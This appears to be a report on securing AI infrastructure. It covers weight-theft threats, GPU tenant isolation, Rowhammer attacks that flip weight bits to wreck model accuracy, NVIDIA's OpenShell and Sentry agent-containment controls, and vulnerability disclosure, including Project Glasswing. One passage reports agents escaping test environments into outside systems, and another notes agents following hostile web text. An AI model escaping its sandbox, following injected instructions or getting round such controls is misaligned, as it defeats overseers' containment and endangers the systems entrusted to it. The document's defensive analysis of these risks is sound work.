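Karnofsky said during the exchange that he would push for clearer wording in the next version. He then led the rewrite, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, omits the disputed list of attackers. Anthropic instead promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to describe them in regular Risk Reports. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, doesn't define an insider or mention the staff of cloud companies either.

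The same ambiguity now appears in Anthropic's Risk Reports. In the February 2026 edition, Anthropic still lists corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 covers. It still excludes sophisticated insiders, defined by their access to systems that process model weights, which is the wording Karnofsky hadn't been able to explain. Whether a Google technician counts as an excluded insider or as a member of an espionage team is as unclear as it was in November 2025.

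Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers, is now only a recommendation. Williams and Freund regard this as a weaker commitment for the future, but stress that Anthropic hasn't lowered its existing protections.

One of the recommendations applies directly to Google, which hosts Claude and trains Gemini. Anthropic's view is that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, since weights that moved between well-regulated developers would remain under strict control. It wouldn't protect Anthropic's commercial interests, however, and no such regime exists yet.

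According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary, Anthropic acknowledges that neither it nor any other frontier developer can reliably stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. The summary lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave, a second person's approval for access to weights, and hourly logins for privileged accounts. Most of these guard against a thief who comes in through Anthropic's own accounts and devices, but someone who opens a server in a partner's building doesn't need an Anthropic account.

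According to rud.is, Anthropic also expects the problem to grow because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security is uneven. Every provider that serves a model needs a full copy of its weights, so a thief can choose the provider with the weakest protection. The most useful terms for a developer in that position to negotiate with a new provider are that no machine receives the key until it passes the developer's own attestation check, and that there is an independent record of who has opened the servers.

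## Separating tenants and limiting what AI agents can reach

A provider that has shut its own staff out of a model's weights still has to protect the weights from its other customers, who already have paid access to the same equipment and run their own code on it. AI agents pose a related problem, because a company deliberately lets them into its systems and then has to limit what they can do there.

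### Ways of sharing an accelerator

Providers split accelerators among tenants because idle ones are expensive. A small model using 10 gigabytes of an 80-gigabyte card leaves seven-eighths of the memory unused. Dividing the hardware more finely reduces the waste, but the separation between tenants then depends more on software.

| Way of sharing | What separates the tenants | Cost in use of the hardware | Who configures it |
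|---|---|---|---|
| Whole machine | Separate servers; rules on the network and storage | Highest, since anything the tenant doesn't use stands idle | The provider |
| Virtual machine with its own accelerators | The hypervisor, and circuits that limit which memory each device can reach | Tenants share the main processor, but an accelerator stands idle when its tenant does | The provider; the tenant runs everything inside |
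| Hardware partition | Circuits in the accelerator that give each tenant its own memory channels | Moderate, since one tenant can't use another's spare capacity | The provider, or whoever runs the cluster |
| Containers that take turns on one accelerator | The operating system and the accelerator's driver | Lowest | Whoever runs the cluster, often a managed AI service |

A tenant with a whole machine fully controls it, so the provider has to check the firmware before the next tenant arrives. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits a card into as many as seven hardware partitions. Their sizes are fixed, so a tenant that needs slightly more than one partition has to pay for a larger one.

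A container packages a program with the files it needs. Containers run side by side on one operating system, whose core, the kernel, keeps them apart. Several can share a GPU by taking turns. One common scheduler switches between them every 250 milliseconds by default (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025, *GPUHammer*), and one tenant's data can stay in the card's memory during another's turn. This arrangement gets the most work out of a card but separates tenants the least. Guo and Tomlinson warn of breakouts from both containers and virtual machines, but a container shares far more software with its neighbours, so more can go wrong.

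A frontier model fills many whole servers, so its developer seldom has to share a card with other customers. Smaller developers and companies that run small models often do.

### The Container Toolkit flaw

On 17 July 2025 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in its Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to NVIDIA GPUs. Wiz, a cloud security company now owned by Google, had found that attackers could use the flaw to escape a container. According to The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025), the main danger was to managed AI services, which run many customers' containers on the same machines.

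INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.0 out of 10. The flaw is an "untrusted search path", which means a program may load files from a place an attacker controls. This program ran with high privileges while a container was starting. A customer who exploited the flaw could take over the host and then read or alter other customers' work.

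NVIDIA wrote the fix, but whoever ran the host had to install it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists Toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 as affected, along with versions up to 25.3.0 of the GPU Operator, which installs the Toolkit across a cluster. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* gives the repaired versions as 1.17.8 and 25.3.1. The vulnerable start-up step ran by default, so hosts stayed exposed until their operators installed the update or switched off the step. Fidelis Security advises host operators who switch it off to log the change. Customers of a managed service could not install the update themselves or see whether the provider had installed it.

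GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces an assessment in which the US agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the flaw but rated its possible technical impact as total. A provider that ran each customer's containers inside a separate virtual machine faced much less risk, because a customer who escaped the container would still have been inside its own virtual machine. The extra layer uses some capacity, but it protects tenants from container flaws that nobody has found yet.

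### GPUHammer and its successors

GPUHammer is a Rowhammer attack, which changes bits in memory by disturbing neighbouring cells. Lin and colleagues used it to change eight bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out. Many models store their weights as 16-bit numbers, and changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2^16, or 65,536. Making one such change in each of five image-recognition models cut their average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%. Changing less important bits had almost no effect.

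The attack worked only if the attacker shared the card with the victim and the card's error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory detect and repair changes. It was off by default on the A6000 because it uses about 6.5% of the memory and slowed AI work by 3 to 10% in the researchers' tests. They told NVIDIA about the attack in January 2025 and the major cloud providers later. NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on, which the cards' owners had to do themselves. The researchers expected MIG and confidential computing to block this kind of tampering too, since both keep tenants' data in separate banks of memory, but they didn't test either.

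NVIDIA's advice to turn on ECC worked for about a year. In 2026 three further attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, went beyond damaging a model and took control of the server, but ECC still stopped all three. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then reported changing between 73,000 and 378,000 bits per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards with ECC off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With so many changes, some fall in the same small block of memory, where the cards' ECC can repair one changed bit and detect two but can miss three.

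The team took control of a server through an A6000 with ECC on. They could also crash the card about once an hour, and estimated that an A5000 would fail every 20 minutes. A cloud server can take up to 20 minutes to recover, so repeated attacks might keep an A5000 out of service about half the time.

These results apply to four cards of one generation, all of which use a type of graphics memory called GDDR6. Lin and colleagues found no changed bits on the newer GDDR6 cards they tried, or on cards with the high-bandwidth memory that data-centre accelerators use. Nobody has yet shown that this attack works on the chips that hold frontier models. The takeover also needed four days of preparation.

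The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA in April 2026, and also to Google, Microsoft and AWS. NVIDIA asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a notice. Some tenants couldn't follow the earlier advice to turn on ECC, because the cloud provider that supplied three of the four test cards gave customers no way to do so.

Lasting remedies include stronger error correction and memory that counts how often a program accesses each row. Chip and memory makers have to build in these features, so only future cards will benefit. Providers can watch existing cards for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although this misses some attacks. They can also stop sharing the affected cards between customers who don't trust each other, which is cruder but doesn't depend on noticing an attack.

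### Enforcement outside the server

A tenant that rents a whole machine controls its operating system and any security rules the operating system enforces. Providers therefore enforce some rules on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors. The server's traffic must pass through the card, but the tenant has no account on it. AWS's Nitro cards apply the same principle.

NVIDIA's current DPU, BlueField-4, controls which networks, files and storage a server may reach, according to NVIDIA's account of Scale-In, a network design it introduced in August 2026. The card can also load the server's operating system over the network, so the provider's rules are in place before any of the tenant's software starts. The provider writes these rules and gives each tenant an isolated network on the shared equipment. A DPU therefore protects tenants from one another but does not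 limit the provider's own power.

The DPU has to cover every route out of the server. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, each tray of processors has 800 gigabits per second of capacity towards storage and the outside world, and 6,400 towards other servers in the cluster. Covering only the outward connection would leave out eight-ninths of that capacity. Under Scale-In, the BlueField-4 DPU therefore sends the same rules to the network cards on the internal links, which enforce them.

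NVIDIA says tenant software cannot disable or bypass the controls. That is a fair description of the design, but it holds only if the DPU's own software has no serious flaw. An intruder who took over a DPU would control the rules for the server behind it, so a DPU needs the same firmware checks and prompt updates as a baseboard management controller.

### How long a model takes to leave

Gateways can also limit how much data leaves a site. Guo and Tomlinson suggest this for high-security data centres, and Anthropic lists similar limits among its own controls. These limits work because model weights are far larger than most of what a model sends out.

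Take a model with one terabyte of weights, or 10^12 bytes. The time it takes to leave is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 800 gigabits per second, the full speed of one BlueField-4, it takes 10 seconds.
- At 10 megabytes per second, it takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.
- At 100 kilobytes per second, it takes 10 million seconds, or about 116 days.

A theft that takes 116 days gives defenders nearly four months to notice it if they are monitoring, while one that takes 28 hours might be finished over a weekend. These figures assume that the limit covers all traffic leaving the place that holds the weights.

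The strictest limit, 100 kilobytes per second, is also the hardest to operate under. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so the limit allows some 25,000 tokens per second. If each user receives 50 to 100 tokens per second, that serves a few hundred people at once, far too few for a popular service. Copying a new model to another site at that rate would take 116 days, so the operator also needs a faster route with separate approval. The provider usually runs the gateway, but only the developer knows how much traffic its service should produce, so they have to set the limit together.

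A limit on the volume of outgoing data does not protect small secrets. At 100 kilobytes per second, a one-megabyte file of patient records leaves in ten seconds and a signing key in a fraction of a second. The limit also does not stop someone from removing a disk or misusing the model without moving it. It is a poor defence against a misbehaving agent too, because an instruction to delete a database may be only a few dozen bytes long.

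### NVIDIA's move into agent containment

In 2026, several model developers reported that agents had escaped their test environments and entered outside systems. NVIDIA (2026) cites these incidents as a reason to put security controls outside the agent. It had already begun building such controls, introducing OpenShell, open-source software for running agents under restrictions, at its developer conference in March. *AI networking adds security* (Albertson, 2026) describes what followed: Scale-In in August, a monitoring program called Sentry in September, and in October a reference architecture, or template design, that combines OpenShell with NVIDIA's hardware.

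Suppose a bank sets up an agent to answer customers' questions about their payments. OpenShell would restrict it through four components, which NVIDIA describes as follows:

- **Sandbox.** The agent runs in an isolated workspace with access to only certain files and networks. The restrictions still apply when the agent writes a new program and runs it.
- **Supervisor.** A separate program checks each request the agent sends out. It can let the agent read payment records but stop it from making a payment through the same interface. It also keeps the bank's real passwords and keys, and adds them to a request only after approving it, so the agent never holds them.
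- **Gateway.** The bank's staff use it to manage the rules for many sandboxes at once.
- **Policy prover.** When somebody proposes a change to the rules, this tool uses formal logic to check whether the new permissions would stay within a ceiling that the bank has set. If they wouldn't, it gives an example of an action that would exceed it.

The prover may turn out to be the most valuable of these, because permissions pile up over time and a reviewer reading one change can easily miss what it allows when combined with existing permissions. But it checks only the permissions the bank has described to it, so its proof doesn't cover old systems that nobody has modelled.

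OpenShell denies access unless a rule allows it. The A6000's protective setting, by contrast, was off until an owner turned it on. Strict defaults are a nuisance, and a team in a hurry may allow everything the agent asks for. The ceiling helps because the bank's security staff can set it once and the team can't exceed it.

Agents sometimes need a GPU. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime lets me give an AI agent GPU access* (2026) explains that a sandbox's limits on files and networks stay in force when it is given a GPU. But connecting a container to a GPU requires extra software, and the Container Toolkit flaw was in software of that kind. That flaw is a good reason to have a further control outside the server.

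Sentry monitors AI agents from the DPU. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达发布OpenShell参考架构，称可毫秒级阻止AI智能体越权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the October launch, NVIDIA's design runs the model on Vera Rubin systems, the agent's software on separate Vera processors, and the monitoring on BlueField-4 DPUs. In the largest of these systems, the DPU sits on the server's only path to the model. An agent has to call the model before every step, so cutting that connection stops the agent.

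NVIDIA (2026) says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of detecting a violation. That is fast enough to interrupt most tasks, but Sentry has to recognise the violation first. Enforcement needs to be automatic because far more agents can run at once than any security team could watch. CoreWeave, a neocloud, measured more than 11,000 agent environments running simultaneously on a single rack of Vera processors.

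| Control | Where it runs | What it limits | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell sandbox and supervisor | On the agent's server, outside the agent's own program | Files, programs, credentials and outside services | The team that deploys the agent |
| OpenShell policy prover | In the review of proposed rules | What the team may permit | The organisation, by setting the ceiling |
| Sentry | On the DPU | The agent's access to the model and to tools | Whoever operates the DPU |
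| Scale-In | On the DPU and other network cards | Traffic between tenants, storage and outside networks | The data centre's operator |

The deploying team writes its rules in plain text files, and NVIDIA recommends that the team review and track these files like any other code. The model's developer writes none of the rules, but NVIDIA has some influence over any team that never edits the starting set, which comes from NVIDIA's public repository.

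If the bank rents its machines from a neocloud, the bank writes the OpenShell rules and the neocloud controls the DPU, so neither set of rules fully explains what happens to the agent. When Sentry cuts the agent off in the middle of a customer's request, the bank will want to know whether the agent misbehaved or the neocloud had set too strict a rule. The two companies should agree beforehand on who may quarantine an agent, who must be notified and who can restart it.

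Monitoring from the DPU may also conflict with protection against the operator. Albertson quotes Gilad Shainer, NVIDIA's head of networking, saying that security for agents has to cover what happens in memory and storage. Confidential computing is meant to hide memory from the operator, and presumably from the operator's DPU too. A developer that wants both would need to know what Sentry can still monitor when the server runs in confidential mode.

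### For and against enforcement by the platform

NVIDIA's main argument is that "an agent cannot govern itself." A model may ignore its instructions, misunderstand them or follow hostile text on a web page. A rule that runs outside the agent's program doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it still holds if someone persuades the model to try to break it.

NVIDIA compares this to web browsers, which became safer when they began to isolate each page instead of relying on web developers to behave. The comparison holds for isolation, but a browser can deny a page access to nearly everything on the computer, while an agent is useless without access to its owner's files and accounts, so the bank has to open the connections that could do the most damage.

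Outside controls also work with any developer's agent. OpenShell, for example, can run both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A bank that uses both can put them under the same rules and keep those rules if it changes supplier.

However, the bank may find it harder to change its infrastructure supplier. Vellante (2026), in *Nvidia's scale-in play*, argues that the strategy speeds up trust in agents but also strengthens NVIDIA's hold on the industry. NVIDIA already supplies the accelerator, the processor beside it and much of the network. ServeTheHome reported from the 2026 Hot Chips conference that every Vera Rubin system now has a built-in BlueField DPU, whereas a DPU used to be an optional card. Because buyers pay for the BlueField DPU regardless, they have less reason to consider a competitor's. A serious flaw in BlueField's software could also weaken the controls at many data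 centres at once.

This objection applies more to the hardware than to OpenShell. OpenShell's code is public and runs on ordinary Linux machines and the main clouds, so a customer could leave NVIDIA and keep its rules, but it would lose Sentry and need another company's DPU to replace it. Customers that want this option should test their rules on other hardware before they need to move.

NVIDIA announced on 1 December 2026 that CrowdStrike, Databricks, IBM, Palantir and others had adopted OpenShell. 凤凰网 named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the companies working with NVIDIA on the October design. That work could range from making an agent compatible to running every internal test under Sentry, and only the latter would show that these developers trust Sentry with their most capable models.

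The harder objection is that infrastructure controls can't determine what an agent is trying to do. When the bank's agent asks for a customer's payment history, the supervisor can check that the agent has permission. It can't determine whether the agent is answering that customer's question or has misunderstood whose question it is, because the request looks the same on the network in both cases. Tighter permissions reduce the harm, but eliminating it would make the agent useless.

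*At GTC 2026, NVIDIA Stakes Its Claim on Autonomous Agent Infrastructure*, an assessment by the analyst firm Futurum, calls OpenShell necessary for trust in agents but not a complete solution. NVIDIA seems to accept this. Its platform's principles include giving an agent more authority only as its operator can see more of its reasoning, and sharing responsibility among AI labs, enterprises and hardware providers. The developer of a closed model decides how much of the model's reasoning others can see, so NVIDIA can't apply the first principle alone.

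Platform enforcement is worth adopting because it limits the damage an agent can do, whatever the agent's purpose. The bank still has to decide which tasks are safe to delegate, and the developer still has to train a model that doesn't look for ways to exceed its task. It would help the developer to know what its agents were trying to do when a rule stopped them. OpenShell logs each refusal with the destination and the reason, but the log stays on the customer's machines, and NVIDIA's design doesn't require the customer to share it.

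## Finding, fixing and disclosing flaws

Partitions, gateways and network cards can keep tenants and agents apart only if their code is sound, and some of it has flaws. When someone finds a flaw, the vendor's product security incident response team (PSIRT) handles it until a fix is available. A model developer with weights on the affected machines wants that fix quickly, but several other companies may have to act before it arrives.

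### From a report to a bulletin

Suppose a university researcher discovers that a program running on an NVIDIA GPU can take over the whole server. Under the policy that NVIDIA publishes, which dates from February 2022, the flaw goes through roughly these stages:

1. **Report.** The researcher fills in a web form or sends an encrypted email. NVIDIA's *Report a Security Vulnerability* asks for the affected version, the type of flaw, instructions for reproducing it and working attack code. Server makers report through their contact at NVIDIA.
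2. **Confirmation.** PSIRT checks that the flaw is real. It asks the researcher to keep quiet until a fix is out, an arrangement known as coordinated disclosure.
3. **Score.** PSIRT rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10.
4. **Fix.** The timing depends on the severity, the product, the testing schedule and whether the fix has to wait for a major release.
5. **Notice.** NVIDIA may contact affected customers directly, or it may just post a bulletin.
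6. **Bulletin.** NVIDIA publishes enough for customers to protect themselves but no attack code. If attackers are likely to strike soon, it can issue a faster security notice, sometimes before the fix is complete.
7. **Roll-out.** Customers install the fix, and the flaw stays on every machine whose owner doesn't.

NVIDIA guarantees none of this, and warns that "not all issues identified may be addressed." Lawyers often add such disclaimers, and NVIDIA does fix many flaws, but the policy is not a service commitment to developers.

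NVIDIA is vaguest about advance notice, and doesn't say which customers it warns before publishing a bulletin or how early it warns them. A large cloud provider that gets a month's warning can update its machines before the bulletin alerts attackers to the flaw, while a small neocloud that relies on the bulletin learns of the flaw when attackers do. Warning every customer early would be fairer, but each additional company told makes a leak more likely.

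Since 1 October 2025, NVIDIA has also published some bulletins in CSAF, a standard format that software can read. An operator can use a program to find the affected machines within minutes if it has an accurate list of its firmware versions, but the new format is little help without one.

NVIDIA now pays for some reports of flaws. Barlow (2025) announced the scheme in *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program* on behalf of Intigriti, which runs bug bounties for other organizations. NVIDIA offers $150 to $15,000, depending on the product and the severity of the flaw. But in August 2026, NVIDIA's page on how to report a flaw still stated that the company had no bounty.

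An independent listing, *NVIDIA Public Bug Bounty*, shows eleven eligible targets, all programming tools and libraries or parts of the Container Toolkit. None is firmware, which can take months of work and special equipment to attack, so this bounty draws paid researchers towards the layers that are easier to study. AMD's bounty pays up to $30,000, according to Wccftech's *AMD Intros “Bug Bounty” Program*. Intel also runs a bounty and takes all outside reports through Intigriti.

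### What a severity score leaves out

NVIDIA scores flaws with version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard. The base score, which cannot exceed 10, combines exploitability (how easy the attack is) with impact (what the attacker gains). If the damage stays within the component that has the flaw, the score is the sum of the two, rounded up to the next tenth. If the attack reaches something outside that component, such as the host beneath a virtual machine, the formula raises both numbers and multiplies their sum by 1.08.

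The table works through three easy attacks that a person already logged in to a machine could carry out alone. Each gives full control.

| Account the attacker needs | How far the damage reaches | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The flawed component | 1.83 | 5.87 | 7.8, high |
| Ordinary user | Beyond it | 2.01 | 6.05 | 8.8, high |
| Administrator | The flawed component | 0.80 | 5.87 | 6.7, medium |

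Nvidia's May 2026 GPU driver update fixed 14 flaws, the most severe of which scored 8.8, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*.

The last row shows how a severity score can understate the risk to a cloud provider. A flaw that requires an administrator's account scores lower because few people in an ordinary company have one. But a customer who rents a whole server has administrator access to it, so every customer of that service already meets the condition. A provider that fixes high-severity flaws within days but leaves medium ones until the next quarter would let any of those customers exploit this flaw in the meantime.

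NVIDIA warns that its vulnerability scores reflect average risk across many kinds of installation, and advises customers to calculate their own. Intel likewise publishes only base scores. A cloud provider can recalculate the scores because it knows how it rents out its machines, but it needs to ask the model developer which machines hold the developer's most valuable weights.

### Why a higher count can be good news

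Buyers sometimes compare vendors by the number of CVEs they publish each year. The numbers need care.

| Vendor and period | Published flaws | Found by the vendor's own staff |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2022 | 243 | 137, or 56% |
| Intel, 2024 | 374 | About 160, or 43% |
| NVIDIA, 2025, credited flaws only | 137 | 19, or 14% |
| NVIDIA, 2026 to late August, credited flaws only | 153 | None credited to a named NVIDIA team |

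The NVIDIA rows count the names on the page where NVIDIA thanks people who found flaws. That page is mainly for crediting outsiders, so the rows almost certainly understate what NVIDIA's staff find. They also leave out any CVE without a credit, and NVIDIA doesn't normally assign CVEs to flaws in its cloud services that customers don't have to fix themselves.

Intel's headline figures are more flattering than those in the table. Intel (2023) credited 93% of the previous year's flaws to its investment in product security, counting 90 that outsiders reported through its bug bounty as well as the 137 that its employees found. Intel (2024) defines "proactive" work in the same way, so a company could in principle score 100% without its own staff finding any flaws.

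Intel reported that 96% of its 2024 flaws were found through proactive work and that 53% earned a bounty, which leaves about 43% found by employees. The employees' share was lower than in 2022, but they found more flaws because the total grew by more than half. SecurityWeek's *Intel Patched 374 Vulnerabilities in 2024* (2025) counts 272 flaws in software, 81 in firmware and 21 in hardware. Intel's own staff found all 21 hardware flaws, which are hard for outsiders to find without the circuit designs.

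A count of flaws depends on how hard people look as well as on how many there are. NVIDIA credited about 39 flaws in 2024 and 137 in 2025. The count probably rose because AI made NVIDIA's products a bigger target for researchers and the new bounty brought in a few more. The products are unlikely to have become more than three times worse in a year. Intel's *Proactive Security Assurance* similarly links the 2024 rise in the company's hardware flaws to continued investment in searching for them.

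Intel (2026) advertises that AMD reported seven times as many flaws in its root-of-trust firmware as Intel did between 2023 and 2025, 85 against 12. But AMD's own staff found 72 of those 85. If AMD had not looked for flaws, or had not disclosed the ones it found, its count would have been 13. Intel also notes that AMD's security processor does more jobs than Intel's, which gives it more code that could contain flaws.

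Comparing only the flaws that outsiders found is fairer, and Intel still does better. Outsiders found 13 flaws in AMD's root-of-trust firmware and none in Intel's. They also found 19 in AMD's firmware for confidential computing and 5 in Intel's. This is evidence in Intel's favour, though outsiders may have spent more time on AMD. Intel also cites a ranking by ABI Research that puts it first and NVIDIA fourth of five. That ranking deserves less weight because Intel commissioned the study, as it disclosed in a footnote to its earlier report, yet calls it independent.

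None of these figures shows how long customers stayed exposed, which matters more to a model developer than the total.

### Updating 10,000 accelerators

Updating a large cluster takes time even after a fix is ready. If the operator of a cluster with 10,000 accelerators takes 2% out of service at a time and each batch needs half an hour, the 50 batches take 25 hours, assuming nothing fails. The cluster runs at 98% of its capacity during the update. Removing 10% at a time would shorten the update to five hours but reduce capacity to 90%. Both approaches lose 5,000 accelerator-hours of computing, so the operator has to choose between leaving accelerators exposed for longer and cutting capacity further.

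This schedule works for machines that answer users' questions, because a gateway can send the requests elsewhere, but it works poorly for training. Training chips depend on one another's results, so removing any of them without a replacement stops the whole job. If a single job fills the cluster and needs ten minutes to restart from a saved copy, 50 interruptions would waste about 83,000 accelerator-hours on restarts alone. Updating every machine during a single stop would lose fewer than 7,000 accelerator-hours in total.

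A developer in the middle of a training run will therefore want to wait for a planned pause, which may be weeks away. Updating every machine at once also risks disabling them all if the update is faulty. The operator can try the update on spare machines and then swap them in, but idle accelerators are expensive.

Other delays come before the first batch. A server maker may have to build the fix into its own firmware, as happened with AMI's BMC flaw. The operator then has to check that the new version works with its drivers, network cards and cluster software. The developer should check that its training code runs at the same speed and gives the same results.

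Confidential computing adds an easily forgotten step to firmware updates. If the developer's key server accepts only a fixed list of firmware hashes, it won't send keys to an updated machine until someone adds the new hash. If a provider updates all its machines without warning the developer, none of them might be able to load the model. The developer also has to remove the old hash afterwards, or the key server will keep sending keys to machines running the vulnerable version.

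### Model developers as flaw finders

Model developers used to depend on vendors to find these flaws, but their models can now do much of the searching. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names NVIDIA, AWS, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and Cisco among the launch partners. Intel also takes part, though it isn't on that list.

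Partners may use the model only for defence. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which the price was $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. A million lines of firmware code is very roughly ten million tokens, so reading it once would cost about $250, plus the charge for output. That price is unlikely to stop a chip company from searching its own code.

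About 40 other organisations got access at the start. Anthropic added about 150 more in June, on condition that they met its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it merged Project Glasswing into a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

A model developer normally has to trust a chip company with its weights. When a chip company uses Claude to search its firmware for flaws, it has to trust the developer, because it may be showing unpublished code to a business that could one day design competing chips. NVIDIA can use Claude through Bedrock or another cloud instead of dealing with Anthropic directly, but someone still has to run the model on NVIDIA's code.

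The process worked well for a flaw that Anthropic found in Firecracker, the open-source AWS program that runs virtual machines. The flaw let a customer with full control of a virtual machine crash Firecracker and possibly run code on the host. In *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), AWS thanks Anthropic, lists the repaired versions and tells anyone who can't update to switch off the optional feature that contains the flaw. AWS also states that the flaw affected none of its services.

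Anthropic (2026) lists other flaws that matter to AI clusters, including two in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user gain higher privileges and one in runc, a program that many container systems use to start containers. No chip company owns this code, but most AI servers run on software of this kind.

Google and OpenAI have also built AI agents that find and fix software flaws. Google's Big Sleep found an exploitable memory flaw in the database software SQLite in 2024. Its CodeMender agent also writes repairs, and Google said in October 2025 that it had used CodeMender to contribute 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. That month OpenAI introduced Aardvark, later renamed Codex Security, which reads a company's code, tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment and proposes a fix.

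NVIDIA credits several teams at Tencent, which trains its own models, for finding flaws. For one flaw, it names Tencent's automated discovery engine alongside the researchers. It credits neither Anthropic nor OpenAI by name for any flaw from 2025 or 2026. We can infer little about Glasswing from this, because NVIDIA would treat anything its own staff found with Claude as an internal discovery.

### Finding has outrun fixing

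Anthropic reported on 22 May 2026, in its first update to *Project Glasswing*, that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic concluded that security was now limited by how fast people could check, report and repair flaws.

Anthropic's public figures for open-source software support this. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list, and Anthropic has since updated its figures.

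| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over a period of just over five months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled in that time, but the backlog tripled. The true number of patches is probably higher, since some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

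By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, far more than had been reported. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%, but only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had reached maintainers. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 reports without that outside check. Some of the roughly 4,100 confirmed flaws that hadn't reached maintainers may be duplicates or already fixed, but anyone who stole Anthropic's list would still learn many ways into other people's systems.

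Outsiders have doubted the quality of the findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security company VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's ledger in September. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the 202 then marked as fixed in the ledger, although it reported 421 patches on its dashboard. The maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, received five findings, one of which was a real vulnerability.

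Garrity's evidence weakens the severity claims more than it weakens the 94% figure, because reviewers count a finding as valid if the bug exists, even when someone has already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. Still, maintainers have to spend time on every report, and several have asked Anthropic to slow down.

The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Anthropic partly answers this with its ledger, which lists a hash of each finding. When it later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. But this works only for the open-source findings. NVIDIA doesn't share the results of its internal testing with outsiders, so its customers can't tell how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws were in NVIDIA's code, or how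 many it has fixed.

Companies may repair their own products faster than volunteers do. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview helped find in a single version of Firefox, and Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. A chip company with paid engineers should manage something similar. But a browser usually updates itself within days, while accelerator firmware updates have to wait for server makers, tests and training runs.

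That delay makes disclosure deadlines awkward for hardware. Anthropic normally publishes a flaw's details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, it shortens the target to seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and brings in an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days. AMI's patch for its BMC software was 15 weeks old when CISA confirmed attacks, so under a 45-day rule the details would already have been public for two months.

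Keeping the details secret for longer wouldn't fully solve this, because attackers can compare the old and new firmware to see what changed, and models like Mythos Preview make that quicker. Anthropic advises developers and operators to release and install patches faster. For AI hardware, the most time could probably be saved in the stages between the chip designer and the rack.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

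The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has set legal deadlines for reporting some flaws since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must report when it has reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited a flaw in its product. It must also report a severe incident that affects the product's security, such as an intruder inserting malicious code into its updates. Reports go through one platform to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

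| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The Act sets no reporting deadline for a flaw that nobody has exploited, so neither the thousands of findings from Project Glasswing nor a researcher's private report to a PSIRT triggers one.

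It covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, including components sold separately, wherever the manufacturer is based. This includes NVIDIA's accelerators and drivers, Intel's and AMD's processors, complete servers and AMI's BMC software. The reporting duty also applies to products on the market before it took effect, which matters for accelerators that stay in service for years.

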